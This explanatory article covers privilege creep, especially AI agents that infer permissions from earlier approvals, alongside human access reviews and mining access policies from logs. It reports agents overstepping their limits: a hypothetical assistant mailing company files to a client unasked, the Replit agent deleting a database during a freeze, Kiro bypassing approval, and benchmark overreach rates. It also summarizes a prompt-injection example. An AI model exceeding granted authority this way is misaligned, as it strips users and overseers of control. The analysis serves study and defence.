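# Privilege creep when AI systems infer permissions from past behavior

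## What does it mean for an AI system to infer a permission from past behavior?

Privilege creep is the gradual growth of a person's or program's access or authority beyond what their current work needs. The term comes from organizations, where staff who change jobs tend to keep the access they had in the old one. It can also happen with AI systems that infer what they may do from what people previously approved, did or left unchallenged. Such a system can treat its own last action as grounds for the next, so its authority grows without anyone deciding that it should.

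### Agents, permissions and prompts

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who wants information about an event from recent emails. The agent searches the mailbox, retrieves messages, summarizes them and writes the summary to a text file. The model chooses these tool calls based on the goal the user states. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) includes memory in the definition of an agent, which must maintain state across several turns of interaction. Without memory, an agent would have no past behavior to consult.

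Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) states the field's classical question as "May this subject perform this operation on this object, under these conditions?" The subject is a person or program, the object is a resource such as a file or mailbox, and a rule determines the answer. A permission is a rule or decision that lets a given subject perform a given operation on a given object. In the oldest models, the rules form a table with subjects down one side, objects along the top, and rights such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Large organizations cannot fill in such a table cell by cell, so in the 1990s they began to bundle permissions into roles. A new payroll clerk, for example, receives all the permissions in the clerk's role. Later systems also considered circumstances such as the device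 in use.

Under the principle of least privilege, which goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a person or program should have only the permissions its task requires. A developer can list those permissions in advance for an ordinary app, because the app does a fixed set of things. An agent's list depends on what the user asks it to do. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. Under least privilege, the agent could open that issue and write in its comment box, but could not access the rest of the site. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs a different set of permissions, which the system has to work out from ordinary language.

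An AI agent can also ask the user through a permission prompt, which halts it before an action until the user allows or refuses that action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's programming agent, Claude Code, at first asked by default before every file write and shell command. A user who clicks "don't ask again" creates an allow rule, a stored rule that lets matching actions run without a prompt.

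### The meeting notes

Suppose an assistant has access to a user's mailbox, calendar and files. After a project meeting, it writes up the notes and asks whether it may email them to a colleague who was absent. The user agrees. A week later, the assistant emails the next meeting's notes to a client who attended. It does not ask first, because the user has already let it send meeting notes to someone involved in the project. The following week, it sends the client another set of notes and attaches the spreadsheet discussed at the meeting. It infers that this is allowed because the client already receives the notes and the spreadsheet belongs with them.

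| Email | What is new since the previous email | What is new since the user's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Notes to the colleague | The user approved this email | Nothing |
| Notes to the client | A recipient outside the company | A recipient outside the company |
| Notes and spreadsheet to the client | An attached file | A recipient outside the company and an attached file |

The assistant treats the approval of the colleague email as a precedent, a past action or approval that a system takes as evidence that a later action is allowed. The assistant then relies on an inferred permission, which is a permission that a system concludes it has from past behavior, without anyone having stated it. The client email then becomes a precedent too.

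Each step changes one thing, for a reason that a sensible person might accept. But the user never agreed to send a company file to an outsider, and might have refused at once if the assistant had put it that way. If each email differs from the one before in a single respect, and no change undoes an earlier one, then after *n* emails without a prompt the assistant is *n* changes away from the only decision a human made. How large the last step looks depends on the baseline, the set of past decisions against which the system compares a new action. The spreadsheet email contains two new things when compared with a fixed baseline, which includes only explicit human grants, but only one when compared with a moving baseline, which also includes the agent's own later actions.

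*Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a similar slide within a single task. A user asks an assistant only to find free meeting slots in the calendar. The assistant finds them, then searches related emails, and may then contact people. According to the paper, the later steps "inherit data, context, or apparent justification from earlier outputs". Checking each call separately would not reveal a problem, because the assistant has standing access to email.

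### What someone granted, what is possible, what the agent believes

By the third week, there are three answers to what the assistant may do. The user gave it permission to send one email to one colleague. Its mailbox credentials let it send anything to anyone. The assistant itself treats sending notes with attached files to this client as allowed.

The range of possible actions is so wide because a grant often loses its details when it is encoded in software. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who permits an agent to send a particular summary to Alice, which the system converts into a general credential for sending mail. When the mail service checks the credential, it finds it valid, so it would also deliver the summary to Bob. All three emails about the meetings would pass the same check.

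Conventional access control mostly works by making people unable to do what they are not permitted to do. As *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) points out, a user without permission under an operating system's access list is unable to act, rather than forbidden to. In law, permission usually concerns someone who is able to act but forbidden to. An agent with a broad mail credential is closer to the legal case, because it is already able to act and is held back by its reading of the user's wishes.

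An agent may also reach things it cannot access directly. The computer scientist Mark Miller reserved the word "permission" for a direct right to use an object, and used "authority" for a program's ability to affect an object without a direct link. *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (2019) sets out this usage formally. An assistant that cannot open the finance folder, but can write to someone who will send it the contents, has authority over the folder in Miller's sense.

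De facto authority covers both routes. It is everything an agent can do in practice without being stopped or prompting the user, whether or not anyone granted it permission. The meeting-notes assistant gained de facto authority from week to week as it stopped asking about more actions, while its credentials stayed the same. An administrator who compared its permissions on the first and last days would find no difference, because a list of credentials does not record which actions the assistant takes without asking.

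### What an agent can read as permission

An earlier approval is the evidence closest to an actual grant, but it leaves unclear exactly what the user approved. The click on the colleague email could have meant "these notes to her", "notes to anyone on the team" or "notes to anyone who asks". *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) separates approval, which affirms one concrete request, from control over the rule that governs such requests; a person can have either without the other. Anthropic encountered this problem when it built a classifier, a second model that judges an agent's proposed actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in most of the misses its staff examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In some cases the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. In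 another the user had said "Clean up the PR", which asked the agent to tidy a proposed code change but did not mention forcibly overwriting shared history, as the agent then tried to do. Anthropic calls such material "approval-shaped evidence".

A record of use is weaker evidence of permission, since it shows that something happened but may not show whether anyone approved it. After a month, the assistant's mail log would show notes to the client every week, most of which the assistant had sent on its own initiative. If everyone else on the team sends spreadsheets to clients, that is some indication of what the company tolerates, but those colleagues may have different clients or contracts, or permission from a manager that isn't recorded in the log.

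Silence after an action is the hardest to interpret. The user may have seen the client email and been content with it, or may never have looked in the sent folder. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, describes how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's production database in July 2025 during an explicit freeze on changes. The founder did not know about the deletion until it was complete, and so had not objected.

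Zhou and Zhang would let an agent use all such material to make choices, but not to expand the permissions it was granted. In their example, the user intends Alice to be the recipient, and the agent may rely on a trusted directory to find her address. If a document contains an instruction to copy Bob as well, following it would be a new disclosure, which needs approval from someone entitled to give it. By this standard, the assistant may use the old emails to learn which address the colleague uses or how long she likes the notes to be, but not to add the client as a recipient.

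OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, takes a similar position. Models should interpret instructions in context, including the user's history where it is available. They must also keep strictly to the scope of autonomy agreed with the user, even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. But there is no sharp line between interpreting an instruction and expanding a permission. If the user says "send the notes round as usual" in the fourth week, the assistant has to look at what happened before to work out what "as usual" means, and that history now includes two emails to the client that the user never approved.

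### Neighboring problems

Much of the trouble with agents' permissions has other causes, such as access that was too broad from the start. Microsoft warned in July 2026 about teams that give an agent an owner's or administrator's role to get a pilot project moving and never reduce it afterward. In one incident that Wang and colleagues describe, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, bypassed a required two-person approval and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. A broad grant is visible in the permission settings, and someone can narrow it. The meeting-notes assistant also holds a broader credential than it needs, which explains how it could send the client email but not why it did.

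In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material the agent will read. OpenAI's example is an article on productivity tips that ends by telling the reader's assistant to search the mailbox for Social Security numbers and forward them to a stranger. Nobody planted anything in the meeting notes. The text that misled the assistant was the user's own genuine approval, so a filter that looks for hostile instructions would find nothing.

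An agent might also gather access for purposes of its own. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue compute, data or credentials as ends in themselves. Anthropic tests every model it releases for goals of the model's own, and reported in March 2026 that it was not seeing such behavior in practice. The assistant in the example, by contrast, is trying to be useful to the user throughout, and its reasoning would seem considerate to anyone who read it.

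Overreach is the concept closest to inferring a permission from past behavior, and the two overlap. An agent overreaches when it goes beyond what was authorized in order to help with the task, with no attacker involved. For *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 test cases in which an agent could finish the job within its limits but had a tempting shortcut outside them. For instance, an agent that has to draft a follow-up email already has the contact record it needs, but can also look through private customer files and a manager's mailbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five Qwen models each completed at least 90% of the tasks, but crossed the boundary in 43 to 61% of runs. For 86% of the tasks analyzed, at least one run by some model succeeded without crossing it.

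These rates come from a stress test designed to tempt models to overreach, so they do not estimate how often agents overreach in ordinary work. The experiment shows that capable models exceed their limits even with no attacker present. But the cues that led them to do so were details in the results of earlier tool calls within one task, so the experiment does not show how much more likely overreach becomes when an agent remembers an earlier approval, as in the client email example.

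### Why anyone would want inference

An agent that inferred no permissions would have to ask before sending each of the three emails and before looking up the colleague's address. Anthropic described this drawback in its own cautious default, which kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Instructions in ordinary language leave most details open, and in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill them in on their own while keeping side effects under control. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists needless check-ins on simple tasks among the habits that make an assistant annoying and less useful.

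Frequent permission prompts may not add much safety either, because Claude Code users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Some reuse of old approvals is hard to object to. Zhou and Zhang note that several tool calls may carry out a single decision by the user, and that a further call within the scope of that decision need not require another approval. If the first email to the colleague bounces, hardly anyone would want to be asked before the assistant resends it. Whether the approval also covers sending next week's notes to the same colleague is a matter of judgment, and an agent that has to decide without asking will sometimes get it wrong.

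## How does unneeded access build up in organizations, and do access reviews remove it?

Organizations had trouble with privilege creep long before they used AI agents. The usual remedy is an access review, a periodic check in which a manager or system owner confirms or removes each person's permissions. In a large review at a European telecommunications company, reviewers removed 1.2% of the permissions on their lists.

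### How access accumulates

An employee who changes departments needs new permissions right away and will ask for them, but nobody has the same reason to ask for the old ones to be removed. In *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control*, which draws on fieldwork in banks, hospitals and other organizations, Sinclair and Smith give the example of Alice, who has the right permissions for her job until she moves to another department and nobody adjusts them. An employee may still need the old permissions at first. GitLab's *Access Review Procedure*, which covers how the software company checks its own staff's access, mentions people who keep supporting their old team during a transition. The next review is then the chance to remove the old access.

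Temporary permissions can outlast their purpose too. Someone given access to cover for a colleague on leave, or for a training course, may keep it after the colleague returns or the course ends. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

New employees can inherit this unneeded access. A manager who isn't sure what a newcomer needs will often ask the IT department to copy the permissions of a teammate with a similar job. The manager knows that the teammate can do the work, but not which permissions the work requires, so the newcomer gets all of them. If the teammate is Alice, the newcomer also gets access to the files of a department where they have never worked. Anyone who later copies the newcomer's permissions will pass that access on. As with a moving baseline, each copy matches the one before it, and nobody compares any of them with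 what the job requires.

Removing a permission is riskier for the person who does it than leaving it in place, according to *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM* (Kern, 2026), a dissertation that reprints papers by Kern and several co-authors. A mistaken removal stops someone from working, so people notice it quickly and blame one person. A mistaken approval has no immediate effect, and everyone who approved the same permission earlier shares the responsibility. Employees may also not know which permissions they need. One organization offered staff incentives to give up permissions they considered unnecessary. Some gave up as many as half, then found they couldn't reach the data they needed for their jobs.

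Excess access also does harm, but the harm may stay hidden for years. In 2007, an employee of Britain's tax authority had to send auditors a couple of thousand sample records from a database of 25 million people. The employee copied the whole database onto disks because that was easier than selecting the records, and the disks got lost in the mail, as Schneier recounts in *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?* (2009).

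Some organizations grant broad access on purpose. Sinclair and Smith heard from several medical institutions that let every clinician who logs in see any patient's data, because working out who needs which records is too complex for them and too strict a rule could lead to deaths. At an oil refinery, the control room password was written on the door so that anyone could get in and turn things off in a fire. So some access that looks excessive on a list of permissions is there for emergencies, and people also have some access that the list doesn't show.

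Sinclair (2013) followed up with two qualitative studies of 52 people at four companies in finance, software and healthcare. *Access Control In and For the Real World* called current practice "dysfunctional at best". Studies like these are good for explaining why people end up with the wrong access, but they can't show how common the problem is.

### How much access goes unused

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a finding that identities, meaning the accounts of people and programs, used only 1% of their permissions across several cloud services. The finding comes from a 2023 report by Microsoft, which publicized it in a blog post about new features of its own access-management products and so had a commercial interest in the result. The figure also counts every permission equally. An administrator role in a cloud service can include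 thousands of permissions, many of them for features the organization using it never touches, so a low percentage is easy to reach and doesn't show how many of the unused permissions are dangerous.

Koishybayev and colleagues reported at the 2022 USENIX Security conference that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed. GitHub is a site where programmers store and share code, and workflows are scripts that test or publish that code automatically. Usually, the workflow had permission to change a code repository when it only needed to read it. The 99.8% includes workflows with any excess, however small. It is also not good evidence that access builds up over time, because a workflow could get the excess from a default setting on its first day.

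Specialists who run access systems give a much lower estimate. Kern and three co-authors asked ten of them what share of permissions in medium and large organizations is excessive, and their answers averaged 22.8%. Part of the gap comes from how excess is defined, because an employee may need a permission that she uses only once a year. But the estimate comes from only ten people in Germany, whom the researchers found through personal and professional contacts. Kern and the paper's lead author also worked for Nexis, a company that sells access-review software.

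None of these figures measures how fast access grows. To find that out, a study would need to track the same people's permissions, and what their jobs require, over several years.

### What happens in an access review

US federal agencies must follow SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its control on account management requires an organization to review accounts regularly, and to notify the people who manage them when a user leaves, transfers or no longer needs access. A separate control on least privilege requires the organization to check whether users still need their privileges, and to remove or reassign those privileges where necessary. NIST lets each organization decide how often to make this check.

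At GitLab, a system's owner, the employee's manager or both review access, depending on how many people use the system. Ideally they see each person's name, account and level of access, and when the account was created and last used, but not every system can supply all of this. For most systems the procedure covers, they review privileged users every quarter and everyone else once a year. They review all users every quarter on systems that fall under US financial-reporting law, and review some other systems only every two or three years.

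GitLab gives reviewers ten business days to complete an access review. They get reminders as the deadline approaches, then GitLab notifies their managers and finally its head of information security. If a reviewer wants to remove someone's access or can't confirm that it is appropriate, the employee's manager has seven days to resolve it. If there is no agreement, GitLab removes the access. It may then check the records to see whether the person used the access after they should have lost it.

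### How well reviewers decide

Practitioners interviewed for *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov, 2014) said access reviews are difficult because of the number of permissions, their technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, human error and exceptional cases. The researchers then designed an interface, AuthzMap, and compared it with two commercial systems in a test with 340 participants (430 according to Jaferian's thesis on the same work, *User-centered design of identity and access management systems*). AuthzMap made participants more efficient in five of seven tasks, more accurate in one and less accurate in another, so it mostly helped reviewers finish sooner.

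Groll, Kern and colleagues obtained the results of one of the telecommunications company's quarterly reviews, in which 855 reviewers had to decide on 71,464 permissions held by 10,891 employees, an average of about 84 permissions per reviewer. Kern reports that the reviewers kept 93.9% of the permissions, removed 1.2% and left 4.8% undecided.

The high approval rate may mean that most of the permissions were correct, not that reviewers were careless. The company also reviews access every quarter, so earlier rounds may have removed the clearest cases. Still, if the specialists' estimate of 22.8% applied to this company, about 16,300 of the permissions would have been excessive. The reviewers removed 887, so they would have caught at most about 5.4% of the excessive permissions.

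The researchers also looked for individual mistakes. They trained a model on each reviewer's decisions to predict what that reviewer would have decided in other cases. Then they had the models of all the other reviewers vote on each approval. At first the models approved almost everything, because the reviewers they were trained on had done the same. The researchers fixed this by giving more weight to models of reviewers who had judged similar employees and permissions. They counted an approval as suspicious if it received less than 60% of the weighted vote.

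This method flagged 33 of the 34,744 approvals for one large application, and experts confirmed that 30 of the 33 were wrong. The researchers chose a strict threshold to keep the number small enough to check by hand, so the real number of errors could be much higher. In one case, a system administrator had approved permissions for two employees who had left the company during the past month. Their manager knew they had left and had marked their other permissions for removal. Other reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too hastily.

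In a laboratory study, Baumer, Kern and colleagues tested how well people review permissions when the right answers are known. They asked 102 students to review 160 permissions in a fictitious marketing department. Half of the permissions were excessive, and a one-page description of each team's work gave enough information to tell which. The researchers divided the students into three groups of 34. One group started with "keep" already selected for every permission, another with "remove", and the third with nothing selected.

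| Answer already selected | Share of permissions kept | Share of kept permissions that were excessive | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 21.0% | 26 minutes |
| Keep | 58.7% | 20.8% | 19 minutes |
| Remove | 51.8% | 22.9% | 21 minutes |

Half of the permissions should have been kept. Nearly all participants made the permissions more accurate, but about a fifth of what they kept was excessive, even though they had all the facts on one page and no risk of offending a colleague. Students who started from "remove" removed more permissions, including more legitimate ones, and the quality of their decisions did not differ significantly from that of the other groups. Two students accepted or rejected everything. Time spent was not significantly linked to quality across all participants, but the six who finished within six minutes made the permissions less accurate on average.

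Some products now advise the reviewer on each decision. Okta's *Governance analyzer*, for example, recommends whether to approve or revoke access, and the company tells reviewers to use the recommendations to supplement their own judgment. The student data give some idea of how much such advice could help. Baumer, Kern and colleagues regrouped the decisions by whether the selected answer happened to be right, and so served as good or bad advice. Of the permissions that students kept, 17.8% were excessive after good advice, compared with 23.8% after bad advice. The students sometimes followed the advice, but even perfect advice would have left many errors.

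### Removing unused permissions automatically

Software can also find permissions that nobody uses. Amazon Web Services announced a tool for this in November 2023. Such tools compare the permissions an account has with the ones it has used during a set period, and administrators can then remove the unused ones. The tools don't depend on a reviewer's knowledge or patience, and they work well for an account that nobody has used since its owner left.

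They work less well for permissions that people rarely need. Suppose the period is 90 days, and an accountant uses one permission only to close the books at the end of the year. That permission would look unused for 275 days of the year. A permission for emergencies might look unused for a decade. A longer period would protect more of these permissions, but would also leave unneeded ones in place for longer.

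One way around this is to remove the permission but let the employee reclaim it in an emergency, which staff call "break-glass" access. Sinclair and Smith describe systems in which the employee has to acknowledge that this is a serious step and that someone will check it afterward. This suits an accountant, who can wait a minute or two, but some emergencies don't allow that delay. A power-grid professional told them that anyone in the control room can do anything, because logging in or getting authorization would take too long in an emergency.

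GitLab makes removal the default in a different way. If reviewers don't finish on time, the people on their lists lose the access under review and have to request it again. A missed review therefore causes a visible problem, whereas in most organizations it leaves the access in place.

### What changes with agents

Agents can accumulate access the same way employees do. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a role for reading data. When the team then wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, they grant it broader access than intended instead of designing a new role, and nobody is likely to revisit the decision.

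People don't use most of their excess access, which is one reason it can persist for so long. Agents are more likely to use it. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a tool with fewer privileges would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases. Agents often have access to more powerful tools than they need. For example, an assistant that summarizes the open issues in one GitHub repository needs two read-only tools. If the user connects it with an older type of access token, it can get about 40 tools that work in every repository the user can access, and 16 of them can make changes.

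Agents also act too fast for periodic reviews. An unneeded permission can stay in place for three months between quarterly reviews, and an agent could use it to disclose data within seconds.

An agent may not appear in an access review. At least every six months, GitLab reviews both people's and programs' accounts on systems that handle payment cards. But if an agent works through Alice's account, the reviewer sees only Alice. The agent's activity could also make her old permissions look current. If it searches her former department's files, the date of last use changes, and a tool that looks for unused permissions would leave that access in place.

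Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity and a named owner, reviewing its access regularly, and requiring new approval when its work changes substantially. These steps would bring the agent's credentials into the review, but not the permissions it has inferred, because those don't appear in a list of credentials.

Removing unneeded access should be easier with agents than with employees in one respect. A reviewer who removes a colleague's access acts against that colleague's interests, and the colleague may complain. Removing an agent's permission creates no such conflict, and the agent can request it again when a task requires it. But a person then has to review each request, and may approve it with no more thought than the reviewers gave to their lists.

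## What can access logs reveal about the permissions people should have?

In an access review, managers judge permissions one at a time. Policy mining instead uses software to look for patterns across the whole organization, either in the permissions people have or in logs of what they did, and to propose rules that fit. Researchers have worked on it for more than twenty years. It is good at recovering the rules behind routine work, but it can't show whether people should have had the access they used or will need access they haven't used yet.

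### Finding roles in a table of permissions

Role mining computes roles, which are groups of permissions, from existing access assignments or usage logs. It usually starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each permission, where 1 means the person has the permission and 0 means they don't. The algorithm replaces this table with two smaller ones, one listing each person's roles and the other listing each role's permissions.

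Vaidya, Atluri and colleagues, in *Role Mining in the Presence of Noise*, state the exact problem as finding the smallest number of roles that reproduces the original table. Let *M* be the table of people and permissions, *U* the table of people and roles, and *P* the table of roles and permissions. The task is to find *U* and *P* such that

*U* ⊗ *P* = *M*

with as few roles as possible. The symbol ⊗ means that a person has a permission if at least one of their roles includes it.

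The approximate problem is to find the fewest roles for which *U* ⊗ *P* and *M* differ in at most δ cells, where the administrator chooses δ. Another version fixes the number of roles and minimizes the number of mismatched cells. Some mismatches are desirable because real tables contain mistakes, and roles that reproduce a table exactly also reproduce its mistakes.

Counting roles is a crude way to choose among solutions, since a few more roles might save hundreds of individual assignments. Li, Li and colleagues, in *Role Mining for Engineering and Optimizing Role Based Access Control Systems*, propose a broader measure, weighted structural complexity. It is the sum of five counts, each multiplied by a weight:

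- the number of roles
- the number of assignments of people to roles
- the number of permissions listed in roles
- the number of links through which one role inherits another's permissions
- the number of permissions assigned directly to a person, outside any role

An administrator who wants no direct assignments gives them an infinite weight. Finding the least complex solution is NP-complete for most useful choices of weights, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Practical algorithms therefore look for a good solution, which may not be the best. The score measures only how compact the rules are, so a low score doesn't show that people should have the permissions.

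### Ana, Ben and Cho

Suppose Ana and Ben work at a hospital and routinely open records A and B. Cho routinely opens record A but has opened B only once, under an emergency override. An analyst builds a table of permissions from the log.

| Person | Times opened A | Times opened B | Row in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 20 | 1, 1 |
| Ben | 20 | 20 | 1, 1 |
| Cho | 19 | 1, by override | 1, 1 |

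The three rows are identical, so a single role that includes both records reproduces the table exactly. That role turns Cho's exception into a standing permission to open B without an override.

The complexity measure leads to the same result. If every item counts as 1 and direct assignments are ruled out, the single role has a complexity of 6: one role, three people assigned to it and two permissions. Keeping Cho out of record B requires a second role, raises the complexity to 8 and leaves one cell of the table unmatched. An algorithm that minimizes complexity or mismatches would therefore choose the single role.

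The analyst could remove overrides from the log before mining, which would change Cho's row to 1, 0. The exact method would then produce two roles. But an approximate method that tolerates one mismatch could still put all three people in one role, and Cho would get access to B even though the remaining data doesn't show Cho ever opening it.

Li and colleagues allow direct assignments partly so that administrators can handle anomalies that don't justify a role. This would help with Cho only if the algorithm could detect the anomaly, but Cho's original row is the same as Ana's.

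### Errors in the table

Vaidya and colleagues show how mistakes spread, using a table of four users and five permissions. Two roles are enough to reproduce the correct table. They then add three permissions that users should not have and remove one that a user needs. Reproducing the corrupted table takes three roles, one of which combines a genuine permission with one that nobody should have. Anyone who later receives that role also gets the wrong permission.

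They generated artificial organizations with 100 or 200 users and 200 permissions to find out how much tolerance helps, and introduced errors equal to 1% to 30% of the permissions granted. Their algorithm picks roles one at a time, choosing whichever covers the most uncovered permissions, and stops when those left are within the tolerance. It recovered the original table best when the tolerance equalled the actual error rate. With a higher tolerance, it dropped more correct permissions. It could discard wrong permissions but not restore missing ones, because it never fills in an empty cell.

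An administrator would rarely know the error rate, and Vaidya and colleagues leave estimating it to future work. They also assume that errors are scattered randomly across the table, but privilege creep is often more regular. Suppose ten newcomers receive copies of Alice's permissions, which still include five from her former department. Those five now appear together in eleven rows, or 55 cells. An algorithm that looks for large shared groups would probably include them in one of its first roles.

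The researchers also tried the algorithm on nine real datasets. In almost all of them, 40% of the roles covered 90% of the permissions. They suggest that administrators check the remaining permissions individually, since these are more likely to be errors, but they had no way to confirm that they were errors. The remaining permissions would also include those of anyone with an unusual job.

### Why a log is only a lower bound

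Some organizations have no table of permissions, for example because the rules are written into a program's code. In *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, Xu and Stoller instead use logs in which each entry records a person, a resource, an operation and a time. Their algorithm combines these entries with facts about the people and resources, such as job titles and departments, to produce general rules.

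Xu and Stoller's central point is that a log gives only a lower bound on what people are entitled to do. If Ana opened record A, the log shows that she was able to open it, but she may also be entitled to open many records she has had no reason to look at. A policy that granted only what appears in the log would deny her access to all of those. *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (Cotrini, Corinzia and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a university computer room. If most students have asked for access and received it, the policy should admit all students, including those who never asked.

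A mined policy therefore has to grant some permissions that nobody has been observed using. In one of Xu and Stoller's examples, the log has three entries for a course's gradebook: a lecturer adds scores, the lecturer reads scores, and a teaching assistant adds scores. The algorithm produces a rule that lets anyone who teaches the course add and read scores. The teaching assistant gets permission to read scores without ever having done so, which is correct under the policy that generated the log. Similar reasoning would mistakenly give Cho access to record B.

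Treating the log as a lower bound also assumes that people were entitled to do whatever it shows them doing. Xu and Stoller allow for some entries that break this assumption and treat them as noise. But Cho's override isn't clearly noise, because the hospital did permit Cho to open B in the emergency, though not in general. An entry with only a person, a resource, an operation and a time doesn't show whether the permission was general or limited to the emergency.

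### Trading over-granting against complexity

Xu and Stoller score a policy by adding three quantities, and a lower score is better:

*Q* = complexity + *w*ₒ × (grants absent from the log ÷ number of people) + *w*ᵤ × (share of log entries the policy would refuse)

A high *w*ₒ keeps the policy close to what the log shows, while a low one allows broader and simpler rules. A high *w*ᵤ heavily penalizes a policy for refusing anything people have done, especially if they did it often.

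The hospital log contains 100 openings, including Cho's override. A rule that lets all three people open both records has a complexity of 6 in this system too, since it lists three people, two records and one operation. It matches the log perfectly, so *Q* is 6. Keeping Cho out of B takes two rules with a total complexity of 8, and those rules would refuse 1% of the entries, so *Q* is 8 + 0.01*w*ᵤ. The stricter policy scores worse with any positive weights.

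If the analyst first removes the override, the result depends on the weights. The broad rule now includes one grant that is not in the log, and with three people its score is 6 + *w*ₒ/3. The stricter policy scores 8, so Cho is kept out of record B only if *w*ₒ is greater than 6.

In their experiments, Xu and Stoller set *w*ₒ to 50*c* − 15, where *c* is the log's completeness, or the share of people's real entitlements that appear in it. For a log that is 60% complete, *w*ₒ is 15, and the stricter policy scores better. When completeness is below 42%, *w*ₒ is below 6, and the broad rule scores better. In practice an administrator has to estimate *c*, so Cho's access to the record could depend on how accurate that estimate is.

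The algorithm can also flag rules as possible noise if they cover rarely used permissions. A rule that covered only Cho's access to B would account for 1% of the log and might fall below the threshold. But the broad rule, which groups Cho with Ana and Ben, covers six combinations of person and record that average about 17% of the log each. Ana and Ben's routine use raises that average enough to hide how rare Cho's use was.

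### How accurate mined policies are

Xu and Stoller tested their algorithm on artificial logs generated from known policies, so they could compare the policies it mined with the originals. It recovered all four of their handwritten policies exactly from complete logs. When logs contained only 60% of people's entitlements, the mined policies still had an average similarity of 0.95 to the originals. A policy that granted only what was in the log would have scored 0.6. Fewer than 3% of the permissions the mined policies granted were ones the original policy would have refused. Generalizing from a log can therefore recover much of what is missing, at least when a consistent set of rules produced the log.

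Real logs may be less complete. Xu and Stoller consider log completeness below 90% a severe stress test. They reason that an earlier team's algorithm added very few grants to those in real logs, and that team considered this a good result. But a policy that adds little to the log may be too strict. Karimi, Aldairi and colleagues (2020), in *An Automatic Attribute Based Access Control Policy Extraction from Access Logs*, warn that a real log may contain only a small fraction of all possible requests. They also expect it to contain noise from misconfigured systems and administrators' mistakes.

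Cotrini and colleagues tested their mining method on logs from Amazon and permission tables from other companies. The method allowed fewer than 5% of the requests it should have refused. This rate can still produce many wrong permissions, because an organization should refuse most possible requests. E-Document, a public test policy for a document service, covers 600,000 possible requests and allows 32,961 of them. Allowing 5% of the rest would add about 28,000 wrong permissions.

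Karimi and colleagues count a mined policy as correct if it reaches the same decisions as those in the log. An algorithm that reproduces an organization's excess access would meet that standard, so even a perfect score on real data would not show that people should have the access the policy grants.

### Emergency overrides in hospitals

Cho's override is an example of break-glass access. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital's electronic patient records. Staff used overrides so often and so widely that the researchers no longer considered them exceptions. Nobody could audit the log for misuse because it was too large and the reasons staff had entered were too uninformative. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which about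 45% of users granted themselves access in this way and opened about half of 100,000 patient records.

When so many people override a rule, it is probably too strict for their work. Rostad and Edsberg thought better logs could help hospitals learn how to reduce the need for overrides. PRIMA, a privacy management architecture from 2007, put a similar idea into practice. *Regulatory Compliance and the Correlation to Privacy Protection in Healthcare* describes PRIMA as refining a hospital's privacy policies based on what the organization does. PRIMA's developers wanted written policies to cover more of the real clinical workflow, so that staff would have less reason to go around them.

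Changing an access policy to match what staff already do may correct a bad rule, but it may also legitimize misuse. If nurses on one ward keep overriding a restriction because their patients arrive before the paperwork, the hospital should change the restriction. If they override it because that is quicker than finding the right form, or because they are curious about a neighbor's records, the log may look much the same. Loosening the restriction in those cases would allow more of what staff do, but patients would have less privacy.

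The change would also remove evidence. When Cho opened record B under the old rule, the log showed an override and a reason, however brief. The new rule would let Cho open B like any other record, so the next analyst to mine the log would find an ordinary permission in regular use.

### Drafting and explaining policies

Cloud providers use recorded activity to write policies for programs as well as people. Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer reads an account's activity log for a chosen period and drafts a policy that allows the actions it finds, which an administrator can then edit. Staying this close to the log avoids the broad guesses that gave Cho access to B. But the draft will leave out whatever the program didn't do during the period, such as restoring a backup after a failure, and will include anything it did that it shouldn't have. The same applies to a policy drafted from an AI agent's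 own activity.

Administrators can correct such a draft only if they understand it. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (Kumar, Sundaram and Sural, 2026) presents LANTERN, a system that turns logs into policies in plain English. A language model writes the code to read the log files, a conventional algorithm mines the rules, and a language model then explains them for managers. When the researchers gave a language model the raw log and asked it to do everything, its results got worse once the log exceeded about 500 entries.

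With the conventional algorithm, LANTERN's rules covered all the permissions in artificial logs once there were 600 to 800 entries. On artificial logs from an organization that granted access file by file, without general rules, coverage levelled off at 80% to 89%. The researchers consider this appropriate because the remaining permissions followed no repeating pattern, but people may still need some of them.

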